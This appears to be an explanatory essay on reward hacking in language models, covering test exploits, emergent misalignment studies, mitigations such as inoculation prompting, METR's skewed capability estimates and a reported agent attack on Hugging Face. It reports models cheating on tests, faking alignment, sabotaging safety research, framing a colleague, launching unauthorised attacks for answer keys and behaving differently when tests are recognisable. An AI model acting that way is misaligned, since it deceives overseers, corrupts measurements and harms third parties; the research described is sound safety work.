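Coding tasks often base the reward on unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes passing such tests as a proxy for working code.

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number. It earns 1 point if the function passes three tests (15 should give 5, 28 should give 7 and 97 should give 97) and 0 otherwise. A function that only stores these three answers earns the same point as a correct function but is useless for every other number, so this is a reward fault by the ranking test. If the model's honest attempts are correct 60 per cent of the time, they earn 0.6 points on average, so training will favour the stored answers,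 which always earn 1.

Training can quickly reinforce a trick such as using stored answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, makes several attempts at each task and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while one attempt with stored answers passes and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the trick scores 0.875 above average and the algorithm makes the trick more likely. Once every attempt uses the trick, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that task.

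The fault is worse if a test is wrong. If the second test expects 14 instead of 7, a correct function always fails, and the agent can pass only by using a trick or adding a special case for that input.

A learned grader can have subtler faults. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively.

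### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks with exploitable graders, taken from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that it cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

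Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and published the training environment. It contains 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt includes hints on how to pass them anyway. They measured misconduct with ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the replies. The other two came from office scenarios. In one, the model is a trading assistant that can fabricate a colleague's legal violation, and doing so would lead the firm to expand its AI trading programme.

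Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat on the coding problems, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. By the end of training, the models that cheated passed almost every problem that way. Their average misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs.

Other attempts have had weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced only part of the effect in open models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a case in which cheating did not lead to severe misconduct. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, but nobody has shown which differences matter.

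In the largest test so far, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model carried out unauthorised attacks to obtain an answer key, which it never did before this training. It also gave dangerous advice when a grader would reward that advice. The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not raise the score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

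### Which changes reduced the misconduct

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three changes worked in the original Anthropic study, including preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training based on human feedback, in which the model earns reward for answers that people prefer. The variety seems to matter, because Rogero reports that safety training based on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

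The third change, inoculation prompting, leaves the faulty tests in place but adds a statement to the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the misconduct does not spread to other situations. Jose and Stastny confirmed this in their own environment, where the inoculated models had misconduct scores close to those of models that had never cheated. Training on a version of the tasks without the exploits also kept the scores low.

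Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation. However, their models rarely misbehaved in most of the tests to begin with, as a reader of their post points out, and the error bars were fairly wide, so any improvement would have been hard to detect.

Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Misalignment* that common remedies can leave the misconduct in place but hide it until a particular context triggers it, so even a successful result may not hold in every situation.

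Changing what the model appears to believe before training proved unreliable. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way to expose weak tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when a critic argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. They suggest that the documents may have strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct. This explanation is tentative because they used only one model and one environment.

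General training in good character didn't prevent cheating either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) took two models with this training and trained them further on exploitable coding tasks, and both learned to cheat.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training algorithm instead. They found that the parameters of models that learn to hack the reward move in noticeably different directions during training from those of models that don't. Their method restricts updates to the directions seen in training runs without reward hacking. On mathematical problems, this delayed reward hacking but did not fully prevent it.

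### Whether this is an emergent failure

Cheating on a faulty test is an ordinary reward fault. Someone who knows nothing about the network can compare the three tests for the prime-factor function with the task and see that code returning stored answers would pass.

The wider misconduct is harder to classify. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training "emergent misalignment". The model received no reward in training for framing a colleague, because the coding tests do not score office emails. The ranking test therefore cannot classify that behaviour, and a review of the reward function would not have revealed it.

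This misconduct fits the systems-theory sense of emergence, in which a failure comes from how parts interact. The same coding problems and tricks led to misconduct without the inoculation prompt and to little or none with it. The harm therefore depended on both the reward and the context in which the model earned it, and probably also on what the model had learned earlier about people who cheat.

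These results are not evidence that two learned features interact inside the network. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work that found features representing a misaligned "persona", which control how widely such misconduct spreads. If a single such feature controls both cheating and other misconduct, strengthening it would be enough to explain the results. Researchers would need to ablate it together with other features to find out whether they interact.

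Other experiments support the idea of a general tendency to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about what the grader would reward and what others, such as the developers or the user, wanted, and compared how much each kind of information changed the models' behaviour. Models that had learned to cheat responded more to the claims about the grader than the original models did. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a collection of narrow tricks would not explain the increase. It was much larger in one of the two models tested than in the other.

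### How cheating distorts a measurement

A faulty test also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method the task forbids. METR's estimate from the test depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

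| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate depends heavily on whether cheating counts as success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which puts its time horizon below this task length, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, which puts it above.

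Leaving out the five cheating attempts gives three successes in five, or 60 per cent, but this figure is no more trustworthy. A model may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot solve, so the remaining attempts would be on unusually easy tasks. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Counting cheating as failure correctly measures whether the model did the task as instructed, but it can underestimate capability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

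Other benchmarks have the same problem. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had found a known solution instead of working one out.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third that found the opposite.

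### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that the evaluation's designers had unintentionally made impossible to complete as specified. Honest work always fails on such a task, so any trick that the scorer wrongly accepts does better. Designers can check that each task has a legitimate solution, and they can give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. They would need to verify those reports, or a model could earn the credit by giving up on a difficult task.

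The scorer in this case was part of an evaluation, so its score was not necessarily a training reward. Earlier training may have taught the agents to pursue scores in this way, but METR did not examine the related incidents from training. Rogero argues that training did reinforce the behaviour, because OpenAI's models had already been exploiting an internal system for over two months while training continued. When Qi and colleagues simulated the incident, their model took part in the attack only after it had learned to cheat in training. They conclude, more cautiously, that such learning is a plausible risk factor for the real attack.

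The finding about motive is provisional too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data omitted some of the relevant activity.

### An automated test-and-repair loop

Researchers have begun to automate testing a model, retraining it and testing it again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small open models. They chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

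Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the result, and the agents shared what they learned before trying again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

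closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.76 closes 0.4 of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. If a method closes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 of the gaps on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of their product, 0.2, while the ordinary average would be 0.28. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

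The agents never saw the test questions or any of a further, hidden benchmark. On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test of the methods they chose. They reserved Petri's audits for that test, and the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised only a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

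To check for side effects, the program tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new model lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With 200 questions, each interval extends about 6 points either side of the score, so a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all ten. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably have detected smaller losses.

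Chen and colleagues confirmed that automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. This is the same error as testing 20 equally good policies and reporting only the highest score. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The repaired model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks in the main study.

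These repairs apply to failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after later reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters particularly for reward hacking because the effects of character training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* did not last through exploitable coding tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

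### What carries over from control

Separate measures work for language models much as they do for drones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems, each with one secure grader and several graders with known weaknesses. A solution that passes a weak grader but fails the secure one very likely exploits the weak grader. *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a high pass rate is a sign of cheating rather than skill.

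Testers also need cases that weren't used in the repair. When EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS models on one set of tricks, the models became more likely to use other tricks that weren't in the training. Qwen models did so only when asked to cheat. A developer who closes the known loopholes and retests only those could miss the use of other tricks.

Other parts of the procedure are harder to transfer. A tester can vary the wind speed in a drone test from 0 to 20 m/s and cover the range evenly, but a request to a language model can be almost any text, and an agent with tools can take thousands of different steps in response. Testers have no agreed distribution of tasks from which to draw random tests, so a confidence limit applies only to the kinds of task they sampled.

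Hazards are harder to list for the same reason. The drone had three hazards, and one measurement of distance covered the most important. For an agent with access to a computer network, the analyst would have to anticipate attacks on organisations unconnected with the task. Such failures are hard to recognise even afterwards. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident was discovered only later.

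Unlike a drone, a language model may recognise an evaluation and act differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. For a drone, about 3,000 random runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but for a model that can identify tests, they support that limit only in situations that look like tests. A related difficulty is that the model Qi and colleagues trained behaved well wherever no grader was present. Testers therefore need to vary whether a grader is visible and what it appears to reward.
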